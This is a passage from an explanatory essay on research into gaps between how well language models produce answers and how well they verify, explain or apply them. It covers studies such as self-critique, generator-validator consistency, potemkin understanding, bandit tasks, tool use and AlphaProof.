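A year before the paradox paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared three abilities in models the team had trained at OpenAI: producing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and writing a critique that identifies the flaw. In one task, the model added two six-digit numbers. If it gave 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a good critique would point out that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4.

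To put the three abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how good the final answer was under three procedures:

1. For generation, they took a single answer from the model.
2. For discrimination, they took two answers and kept the one that the model rated less likely to be flawed.
3. For critique, they took two answers, had the model criticise both, and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism.

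Suppose a model adds correctly 60% of the time. If its two answers are independent, both are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Choosing between them matters only when exactly one is right. If the model's ratings pick the right answer in 80% of those cases, the final answer is right 36 + 0.8 × 48 = 74.4% of the time. If its critiques pick the right answer in 90% of them, the figure is 36 + 0.9 × 48 = 79.2%. Accuracy is then 14.4 points higher with discrimination than with generation alone, and another 4.8 points higher with critique.

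In the real experiments, discrimination and critique consistently beat generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. This is easy to achieve, because any way of choosing that is better than chance will beat generation. The comparison between discrimination and critique is more revealing. The models were better at critique on reading comprehension and addition problems, but better at discrimination on summarising and a type of logic puzzle. The gap on summaries did not clearly narrow in larger models.

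Saunders and colleagues think their models may have known about flaws in summaries that they did not put into words. If so, the models resembled Ryle's wit, who can recognise a bad joke but can't say what is wrong with it. But they also suggest another explanation. A model might have recognised the writing style of a person whose summaries often had flaws, and marked down the summary without noticing a flaw in it.

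Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, tested whether models judge answers consistently with how they generated them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that always answered "True" would seem perfectly consistent if it were asked only for right answers, so the researchers also asked for wrong ones. For example, a model asked for a right and a wrong answer to 89,541 − 9,374 wrote 80,167 and 98,815. It is consistent on both if it later calls the first true and the second false. If it calls both true, it is consistent only on the first.

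GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average. It scored 95% on trivia questions, 76% on arithmetic and 52% on a task about writing in character, where guessing would score 50%.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that writes 7 + 8 = 16 and then accepts it is consistent but wrong both times, while one that writes the same answer and then rejects it is inconsistent, even though its second judgement is right. The consistency score can therefore show that a model's answers and its checks disagree, but not which is right.

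This measure also covers only the answers a model writes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared a model's probabilities for a range of possible answers. The following invented example has three ways to complete "A poodle is a kind of".

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "yes" when asked if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 30% | 99% |
| mammal | 0.1% | 98% |
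| cat | 1% | 2% |

RankAlign converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. The log-odds are −0.8, −6.9 and −4.6 for writing, and 4.6, 3.9 and −3.9 for answering yes. Their correlation is only 0.21, because the model answers yes for "mammal" but almost never writes it. If it wrote "mammal" 20% of the time, the correlation would be above 0.99.

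Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals but was unlikely to produce that answer when completing a sentence. It also made the opposite error. "Fruit" was its most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. Across many questions about categories, its scores for completing sentences and for judging answers had a correlation of 0.76. For synonyms, the correlation was 0.58.

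Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank answers the same way in both modes, which raised the correlations between the two to 0.94 and 0.77. On synonyms, however, its writing probabilities became worse at separating right words from wrong ones, with accuracy falling from 78% to 51%.

A low correlation may not even be a fault. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers point out that a model asked to name a noble gas is unlikely to write "helium" and "oganesson" equally often, though both are correct. A good model should say yes to both when asked, but it can write one far more often than the other without contradicting itself. The paper therefore corrects for how common an answer is, by comparing the model's probability of writing it when asked for a right answer and when asked for a wrong one:

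corrected score = ln P(answer, if asked for a right one) − ln P(answer, if asked for a wrong one)

Suppose a model writes "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. Each answer is 100 times more likely when it is correct, so both get a corrected score of about 4.6, the natural log of 100. A model may rarely write a correct answer because people rarely write it, and it may leave an unusual but correct point out of an explanation for the same reason.

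### Why the gap goes both ways

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. One of Li and colleagues' questions starts from 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks the model to change one number on the left so that the total is 52. To solve it, the model has to consider changing each of the four numbers. To check that replacing the 4 with a 1 works, it only has to calculate 19 + 33.

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route through 20 points by looking up 20 connections. Finding one by trial and error could take 19! ÷ 2 attempts, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every large network.

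In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to prefer Hamiltonian cycles to other routes. On new networks, it ranked the correct cycle above the incorrect one 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct cycle itself.

Razin and colleagues also proved that a model can learn to recognise answers in this way without learning to produce them. Their model ranked a route by how much training had raised its probability. For example, training might raise the probability of writing a correct route from one in a billion to one in a million and leave the probabilities of wrong routes unchanged. The model would then rank correct routes above wrong ones every time, but would write a correct one only once in a million attempts.

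Something similar may happen with hard questions in general. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, gave 500 difficult exam questions to increasingly capable OpenAI models, from o3-mini to o3, and had the models judge one another's answers. Accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. Most answers to questions this hard are wrong, so a model that rejected every answer would also score well as a judge. The rise from one model to the next is therefore better evidence than the scores.

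The advantage can disappear when a task has many acceptable answers. A model asked to summarise an article can write any of thousands of good summaries and leave out details it isn't sure of. A model that has to choose between two summaries may have to judge a detail it would have left out. West and colleagues' hard wrong options required this kind of judgement, since each differed from the truth in a name or two.

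The paradox paper also reports the opposite result. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to write text under strict rules, such as a sentence of ten words with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" tenth. Few sentences satisfy such a rule, and GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text followed the rules than at following them. The same model could therefore be better at either producing or recognising correct answers, depending on how many right answers a task allowed and how plausible the wrong ones were.

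### Recognising facts

Facts are a different case because some, such as the name of a stranger's dog, can't be worked out. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps from computational ones, such as the Hamiltonian cycle, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. The researchers studied how factual gaps arise by teaching eight open models invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text worded each fact in ten ways. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right.

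Every model got better at verifying answers before it got better at generating them. For a time, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but could not name it. More training usually closed the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to verify it declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, so it verified correctly 84% of the time.

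Part of that 34-point gap comes from the question format. Someone who knows nothing about basketball will get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but will hardly ever guess a final score. If we rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0% and a perfect result earns 100%, the verification score becomes (84 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 68%. The generation score stays at about 50%, so the gap shrinks to 18 points.

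More reasoning effort did not close the factual gap. This is unsurprising, because intermediate steps can help a model work out a sum but can't supply a basketball score it never learned.

The most troubling result came when the researchers replaced the cure in all the training sentences with a new one and continued training. The models switched to writing the new cure, but when asked about the old one, they confirmed it too. The training text contained no statement that the old cure had stopped working. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with the American pop charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given position if it had held that position the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten.

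Testing these models only on true statements would have missed the problem, because a model that accepts every familiar-sounding statement would get full marks. To show that a model recognises the right answer, the test must also include wrong answers that are likely to sound familiar to it.

### Judging one word at a time

Developers increasingly have models write the answer keys and tests for marking other models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that can judge answers can also list all the right ones. In the simplest task, the model got 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit it.

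The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model includes wrong words and when it leaves out right ones. For a list,

F1 = 2 × right words listed ÷ (words listed + right words in all)

If five of the 15 words have a double letter and a model lists four words, three of them correct, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67.

A harder task used computer programs. The model either judged whether a program did what its description required, or read the description and wrote tests with inputs and expected outputs. Chen and colleagues scored the tests by whether they accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones. They ran both tasks on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning mode off and then on.

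| Model and task | Reasoning mode | Judging (F1) | Listing or writing tests (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, words | off | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1, words | on | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, words | off | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, words | on | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1, programs | off | 0.867 | 0.558 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.1, programs | on | 0.918 | 0.477 | 0.441 |
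| Claude Opus 4.8, programs | off | 0.924 | 0.650 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, programs | on | 0.960 | 0.864 | 0.096 |

Reasoning mode almost removed the gap for words, probably because the model could go through the list one word at a time before answering. People do the same when they scan a list, so comparing the model with people while reasoning mode is off puts the model at a disadvantage. On programs, reasoning mode helped Claude a great deal but did not help GPT-5.1, whose score fell from 0.558 to 0.477, a difference within the range of chance.

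Chen and colleagues had three smaller open models write the rule for the word lists as a short program. The programs picked out the right words almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.978 to 0.999. The same models scored 0.60 to 0.76 when judging words one at a time and only 0.26 to 0.48 when listing them. The prompt had given them the rule, so restating it was easy, but someone who saw only the programs would have badly overestimated how well the models could use the rule themselves.

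The test-writing failures were also uneven. One of the smaller models chose inputs that could expose faulty programs but often miscalculated what a correct program should return for them. After the researchers replaced its wrong expected outputs with those of a correct program, its tests rejected about 95% of faulty programs. A single F1 score would have hidden this difference between choosing inputs and predicting outputs.

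Chen and colleagues also had models review answer keys that contained planted errors. The models noticed an added wrong word much more often than a missing right one. Models may likewise be worse at noticing a missing step in an explanation than a false sentence, because a missing step leaves no text to object to.

### Is recognition a better test of understanding?

If understanding is a connected set of abilities, a gap between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them is some evidence that these abilities are only loosely connected, whichever is stronger. But the consequences for anyone reading the model's explanation depend on which one is stronger.

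A model's good answers are weaker evidence of understanding if it can't tell them from bad ones. This is the false-positive problem, and West and colleagues reported this kind of failure. When a model recognises good answers that it can't produce, a poor explanation may come from difficulty in finding or writing down the answer. It is therefore weaker evidence against understanding than the same explanation from a student. This supports Queloz and Beckmann's point that a model may contain a sound procedure and not use it.

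A positive gap does not show that the model understands what it recognises. A model can pick the right basketball score because it looks familiar, and there is nothing about a basketball score to understand. It might also mark down a poor summary because of who seems to have written it. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is a real and useful ability, but it only requires following a short procedure, which a model could do without knowing anything else about networks.

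A gap also doesn't show that models differ from people. Most people who can tell a good novel from a bad one couldn't write a novel themselves. To test premise 3, researchers also need human scores on the same tasks. West and colleagues collected some for the selective test, but the models they tested are now obsolete. I know of no equally broad comparison for current models in reasoning mode.

One practical advantage of recognition tests is that fluent writing can't sway the marker, because a multiple-choice answer contains no prose. However, the style of the options can still give the answer away or mislead.

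How much such a test adds to an explanation depends on whether a model without understanding would fail it. In the invented example from earlier, a good explanation had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Suppose the model also answers a four-option question correctly 95% of the time if it understands and 40% of the time if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. If the two results are independent given whether the model understands, the ratios multiply to about 2.8, and a 50% starting probability of understanding rises to 74%. But if the stored text that lets the model explain the topic also lets it spot the right option, a model that explains well will pass nearly as often without understanding as with it. The second ratio is then close to 1, and the probability stays near 54%.

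Recognition is therefore a different test of understanding, not a better one, and it is most useful when the familiar answer is wrong. For the invented planet with the ten-degree tilt, an examiner could ask the model to choose between a polished paragraph that attributes the warm season to the tilt and a clumsy one that correctly attributes it to the planet's distance from its star. A model that relies on the usual explanation of the seasons would choose the polished paragraph.

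## Explaining a concept and using it

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to produce text in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. It seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme when it was shown the result.

This is an explanation-use gap, in which a system explains a concept correctly but then fails to apply it. If such gaps are common in models and rare in people, premise 3 is doubtful, because a good explanation would be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

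### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues named potemkin understanding after the façades that supposedly made poor Russian villages look prosperous. To define it, they start with X, the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations people can have, and F_l is the set language models can have.

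A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding if it also gets every question in S right, but f ≠ f\*. Each piece of text it gets wrong is a potemkin. A small invented example illustrates this for the haiku.

| Interpretation | "The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
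|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If these are the only two mistakes people make, the definition alone is a keystone, because both people get it wrong. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone, because the second person gets it right despite the mistake. The model accepts the definition but also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, so it has potemkin understanding.

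Examinations designed for people are therefore valid for models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to be in F_h too. The logic is sound, but it depends on a factual claim about people. If somebody had memorised the definition of a haiku but never counted syllables, that person's row in the table would be 1, 1, 1, the same as the model's. The definition would then no longer be a keystone, and the model's pattern of answers would be one that people also produce.

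The definition is also very strict. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one difficult line interprets that line differently from f\*, and so has potemkin understanding under this definition. Everyone makes such mistakes sometimes, so it is more useful to compare how often models and people fail to use concepts they can define.

### How often seven models failed

The study's 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each was its definition. The researchers then looked at three tasks for the concepts a model had defined correctly. In the classification task, the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so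 that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, wrong answers | Generating, failures | Editing, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
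| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published rate for classifying, 0.55, is twice the share of wrong answers, so models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, not 55%. Doubling puts guessing at 1, because someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, 0.55 is the share that it guesses. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled.

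Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. Raw classification error rates averaged about 21% in game theory, 27% for literary techniques and 35% for psychological biases. In game theory, the right answer follows from the numbers. For the biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Another psychologist would presumably disagree with that majority sometimes.

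The extra conditions also made the tasks harder. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, where a prompt might require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. A model can know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to meet those conditions. One condition, taken literally, is impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game the players get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. This affects one concept at most, so it can't explain much of the 40%.

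Defining a concept may be too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications, then checked whether models that passed could get ten further questions right. They found only modest improvement. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with a 95% chance of answering each independent question correctly would do so only about 60% of the time.

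The models' 94.2% success rate on definitions limits how much evidence of understanding a correct definition can provide. Suppose the models understood half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To reach 94.2% overall, they must also have correctly defined 88.4% of the concepts they didn't understand. The likelihood ratio of a correct definition is then 100 ÷ 88.4, or about 1.13, which is the highest it can be if the models understood half of the concepts. A correct definition would raise a 50% chance of understanding to 53%. The ratio is close to the invented 1.2 in the opening example, and it doesn't depend on which half the models understood.

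### When models mark their own work

A model might fail because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of a concept, or because its ideas conflict with one another. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, and then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each of its texts was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's judgment didn't match what it had been asked to write. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03, which means it did so 1.5% of the time. A low score shows only that a model is consistent, and a model that writes 7 + 8 = 16 and then accepts it is consistent but wrong.

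A second procedure does away with human markers altogether:

1. The model answers a question from a standard multiple-choice examination.
2. If it is right, it writes five more questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and then alters each answer to introduce a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it judges both versions. It should accept the original and reject the altered one.

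The published potemkin rate is twice the share of judgements that come out the wrong way. It averaged 0.62, which is 31% of judgements.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. It leaves out wrong answers that the model accepts, so the true rate should be higher. When a model rejects its own answer, they argue, either the answer or the judgement was wrong, and in both cases the model has misunderstood something. In their example, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins and later marked that as incorrect. The answer was right, because the brothers' parents are the pair's great-great-grandparents, so the judgement was wrong.

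The argument works for the original answers but not for the altered ones, where a model is marked down for accepting the answer. Imagine a model that answers and judges perfectly, but half of whose "subtle errors" turn out to be harmless rewordings. It correctly accepts those, and they make up a quarter of all its judgements. The potemkin rate is double that share, so the model scores 0.50 even though its only failure was in introducing errors. That failure could reflect a weak grasp of the concept, but the model may also have made its changes too small because it was asked for subtle ones.

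Even when a model rejects one of its original answers, the reason may not involve the concept. Under the judging instructions, an answer passes only if it is "completely correct", including its reasoning, so a model can reject its own answer because of an arithmetic slip or an ambiguity in the question it wrote. Doubling a lower bound also doesn't produce another lower bound on the share of errors. The procedure measures how often a model disagrees with itself on questions it wrote, which could be higher or lower than how often it misunderstands a concept.

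The incoherence scores clearly don't confirm the potemkin rates. If both measured conceptual confusion, models with higher incoherence should tend to have higher potemkin rates. Across the nine models, the correlation is about −0.5, though nine are too few to conclude much from the minus sign. For example, o3-mini has the lowest incoherence (0.03) but a potemkin rate of 0.66, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an incoherence of 0.61 and a potemkin rate of 0.36.

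### Students who can state Newton's third law

The study has no human scores, so it doesn't measure how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet or a weakly dominant strategy would fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues support the comparison with people by giving selected examples of models' mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make.

Physics teachers have studied a similar gap in students for decades. The *Force Concept Inventory*, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992, is a multiple-choice test about everyday situations that requires no calculation. In one situation, a large truck collides head-on with a small car. Newton's third law says that the two exert equal forces on each other, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck exerts the greater force. In *Who Needs Physics Education Research!?*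 (1998), Hestenes reported that nearly 80% of students could state the third law at the beginning of an introductory course, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

So at most about 15 of every 80 students who could state the law understood it, assuming that the number who could state it hadn't fallen by the end. The likelihood ratio is at most about 1.3, almost as low as the models'. These figures show that many people have the row 1, 1, 1. They don't show that students do worse than models, because Hestenes's "fully" is a high standard.

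Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, writes in *Peer Instruction* (1997) that one student given a test of this kind asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or the way the student actually thought about these things.

This affects what "explain" has to mean in premise 2, but doesn't refute the premise. Stating a law is the easiest kind of explanation to memorise. A student who can also say why the car comes off worse even though the forces are equal (it has less mass, so the same force changes its speed more) is much more likely to understand the law. The potemkin benchmark tested models on definitions, which are a poor test of understanding in students too.

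The physics results also support half of what Mancoridis and colleagues say about people, since human misunderstandings of force are few and regular. The inventory's wrong options come from a short list of common beliefs, such as that bigger or more active objects push harder, and students choose them repeatedly. A student who gets the truck question wrong has a different theory of force. GPT-4o's mistake doesn't seem to come from a different theory of rhyme, because the model explained the scheme correctly and identified that its own words broke it.

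Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change each day. Each day's jurors read the notes left by earlier ones and add their own, some expert and some careless, until the jury has to give a verdict. The verdict can be wrong even when some of the notes are sound. On this view, a poor verse doesn't show that the model's correct explanation of the rhyme was empty, and a model that can also spot the mistake has some real ability behind its explanation. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains also do many things at once, but they think people, unlike current models, have learned to coordinate those processes well enough for one ability to be a fair guide to the others.

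The model's kind of failure is harder to guard against than the student's for someone who depends on the answer. A teacher can uncover the student's theory with one question about a truck and then predict most of the student's other mistakes. There is no similar way to predict when a model that sometimes fails to apply a concept it can explain will do so.

### Doing something other than what one has worked out

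*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) uses a comparison of two decimals as its standard example. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. But when asked to *explain* how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly, used the same two numbers as its illustration and concluded that 9.90 is larger. Zhang uses "comprehension" to mean only this ability to explain, judged from outside as a teacher would judge it.

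Zhang attributes the gap to how the models are built and trained. One cause is that a model learns the meaning of "9.11" from every context where it appears, including dates and software versions. An early Llama model completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number". Another cause is that training rewards a model for predicting instructions and for predicting results, but never for making the results follow the instructions. Zhang concludes that larger models of the same type will have the same problem.

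That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The analysis covers models without tools or intermediate steps, and Zhang grants that both help but considers them workarounds. A model that can't calculate 23 × 17 in one step can write 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 391. People multiply the same way, and we don't usually conclude that they lack competence because they need paper.

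Writing out the steps doesn't always help, however. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, describe a model that did the working correctly and then ignored it. The task was a bandit problem, named after slot machines: the player has 50 turns to press buttons that pay different unknown amounts on average, and wants the largest total. A well-known strategy gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version,

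score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of turns so far and n is how often the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player knows little about. After 14 turns, a button that has paid 0.5 on average over 12 presses scores 0.5 + 0.66 = 1.16, and one that has paid 0.4 over 2 presses scores 0.4 + 1.62 = 2.02, so the second is the better choice. A button that nobody has tried has an unlimited bonus and goes first.

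The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

This failure is more striking than the bad rhyme, because the model had just written the correct result, but it is also narrower. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as the ideal strategy, so it mainly had trouble with exploring. Rewarding smaller Gemma models for good results made them explore more and narrowed the gap. Human gamblers who know they should try other machines also stick with a favourite, but the study gives no figure for how often.

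### Better at acting, or better at explaining

In all of these cases the explanation is better than the performance, but the reverse can also happen. In Chacón Sartori's two experiments, described earlier, the model's actions were better than its explanations when it tuned a compiler, but worse when it tuned the training of a neural network.

In one round of the neural-network experiment, the model correctly identified a problem but failed to fix it. It noted that switching to a different training method had made the process unstable, and the measurements confirmed this. It then limited the size of the adjustments, a standard remedy, but the network's error on new data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

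Chacón Sartori suggests that the results depend on how much the model can observe. Hardware counters give only indirect clues about why a program runs fast, but programmers have published rules of thumb for decades, so a model can pick a good setting without knowing why it works on a particular program. Training a network reveals the relevant quantities directly, which makes diagnosis easy, but the model has to choose a fix from 24 possible changes instead of 12, and the changes interact. The experiments don't separate these influences, and Chacón Sartori offers the account only as a possible explanation. A model that picks good compiler settings for the wrong reasons differs from Ryle's wit, who has the skill but no theory, because the model always supplies a theory.

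A larger and much more tightly controlled test also found good performance with poor explanation. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gave models complete descriptions of small imaginary machines that respond to inputs according to fixed rules. One is a bot that handles changes to a program. Each day it receives two signals: whether the tests passed and whether a reviewer approved. On the first day both are positive, and the change goes forward to review. Both signals are necessary, because the bot would have put the change on hold if either had been negative. On the second day both are negative, and the bot puts the change on hold. Neither signal matters this time, because once a change is in review, the bot puts it on hold whatever the signals are.

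On 1,500 such problems, models had to follow the rules to say what the machine would do, and then name exactly the inputs that were necessary for what it did. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of the steps right in the first task but only 32.1% in the second, counting steps where at least one input mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% and 32.8%. Most errors in the second task came from naming too many inputs, which accounted for over 94% of errors in the models without a reasoning mode.

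These models can apply the rules of a machine better than they can explain its behaviour. This is compatible with the potemkin results, where models explained concepts well and applied them badly, because the two kinds of explanation are very different. Thousands of texts define the haiku, but nobody has written down why an imaginary bot held up a change on its second day. To explain that, a model has to work out what would have happened otherwise, which is what Woodward means by understanding. Models explain much better when training has supplied the explanation.

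Training can reduce this weakness. Holzer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such problems together with general instructions, and its score on a particularly hard set rose from 0% to 12.3%. Training on general instructions alone left the score at 0%.

### What reasoning mode changes

Results are mixed on whether reasoning mode closes the gap, even though it lets a model check each line of its verse before showing it.

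In the potemkin study, DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven models built for reasoning. It made the fewest errors in classifying but tied with Qwen2-VL for the most in editing. In *TempoBench*, turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V3.2's score for naming necessary inputs from 3.7% to 79.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from steps where no input had mattered. Without reasoning mode, the model had named inputs for those steps anyway. On steps where an input did matter, its score went from 24.4% to 24.8%. When Chacón Sartori let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason longer, mismatches between explanation and success fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs ran no faster. The models became more cautious about acting on uncertain guesses, including some that would have worked.

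Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, provide the clearest comparison of one model with and without reasoning mode. They wrote 1,076 tasks, some of which need outside tools (today's weather in Paris), some of which don't (the capital of France), and some of which combine the two. Each model first said which tools a task required, without carrying it out. Then it did the task with the tools available. The score for each part is the overlap between the model's tools and the correct ones:

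overlap = tools on both lists ÷ tools on either list

If a task needs one tool and the model uses that one and another, it scores a half.

| Model and kind of task | Naming the right tools | Using the right tools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, tools needed, reasoning off | 98.7 | 57.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, tools needed, reasoning on | 97.7 | 97.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tools needed, reasoning on | 98.6 | 55.9 | 42.7 |
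| Qwen3-235B, no tools needed, reasoning off | 8.0 | 45.5 | −37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no tools needed, reasoning on | 24.6 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5, no tools needed, reasoning on | 94.2 | 58.5 | 35.7 |

For Qwen3, reasoning mode removed almost the whole gap on tasks that needed tools. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap was as wide as Qwen3's without reasoning. A small gap is a good sign only if both of the scores it compares are high. On tasks that needed no tools, reasoning mode also shrank Qwen3's gap, but partly because the model's behaviour got worse. The rate at which it managed without tools fell from 45.5% to 18.9%.

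GPT-5 correctly said that no tool was needed in 94% of such tasks, but then used one in about 41% of them. It is debatable whether this is a failure to act on knowledge, since a person who can work out a tip in their head may still use a calculator if one is on the table. Li and colleagues count it as overuse because every call takes time and costs money, but it is weaker evidence about understanding than a model's failure to make a poem rhyme.

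### Proofs that a computer has checked

All of these tests assess competence by marking small tasks. Mathematics offers a more demanding test. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if even one definition is misapplied, however well anyone can explain the argument.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps in the formal language Lean, on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

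These proofs avoid the problems that make explanations weak evidence. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so AlphaProof could hardly have stored the solutions. Lean accepts a proof only if it uses every concept exactly as its definition requires, however polished the prose. It would have rejected Claude Sonnet 4's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

The achievement depends on the search and Lean as well as the language model. The search tries many steps, and Lean rejects those that don't follow. People also translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a proof checker can't detect a translation that changes the problem.

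A finished proof also leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose a model misapplies a concept 27.5% of the time, as the seven models did in classifying, and can try again whenever the checker rejects an attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.275⁵, or about 0.16%. The resulting proof contains no errors, even though the model makes an error in more than a quarter of its attempts. The checker can't come up with the ideas, so the proof is still strong evidence that the model and the checker together can do difficult mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about what the model gets right the first time.

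Outside mathematics and programming, users usually get the model's first attempt. No checker rejects a sonnet that doesn't rhyme or a diagnosis that misapplies a correct account of the disease. The doctor with the puzzling patient sees one explanation and one recommendation, and has to check for herself whether the recommendation follows from the explanation.

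## Whether models' explanations match how they reach their answers

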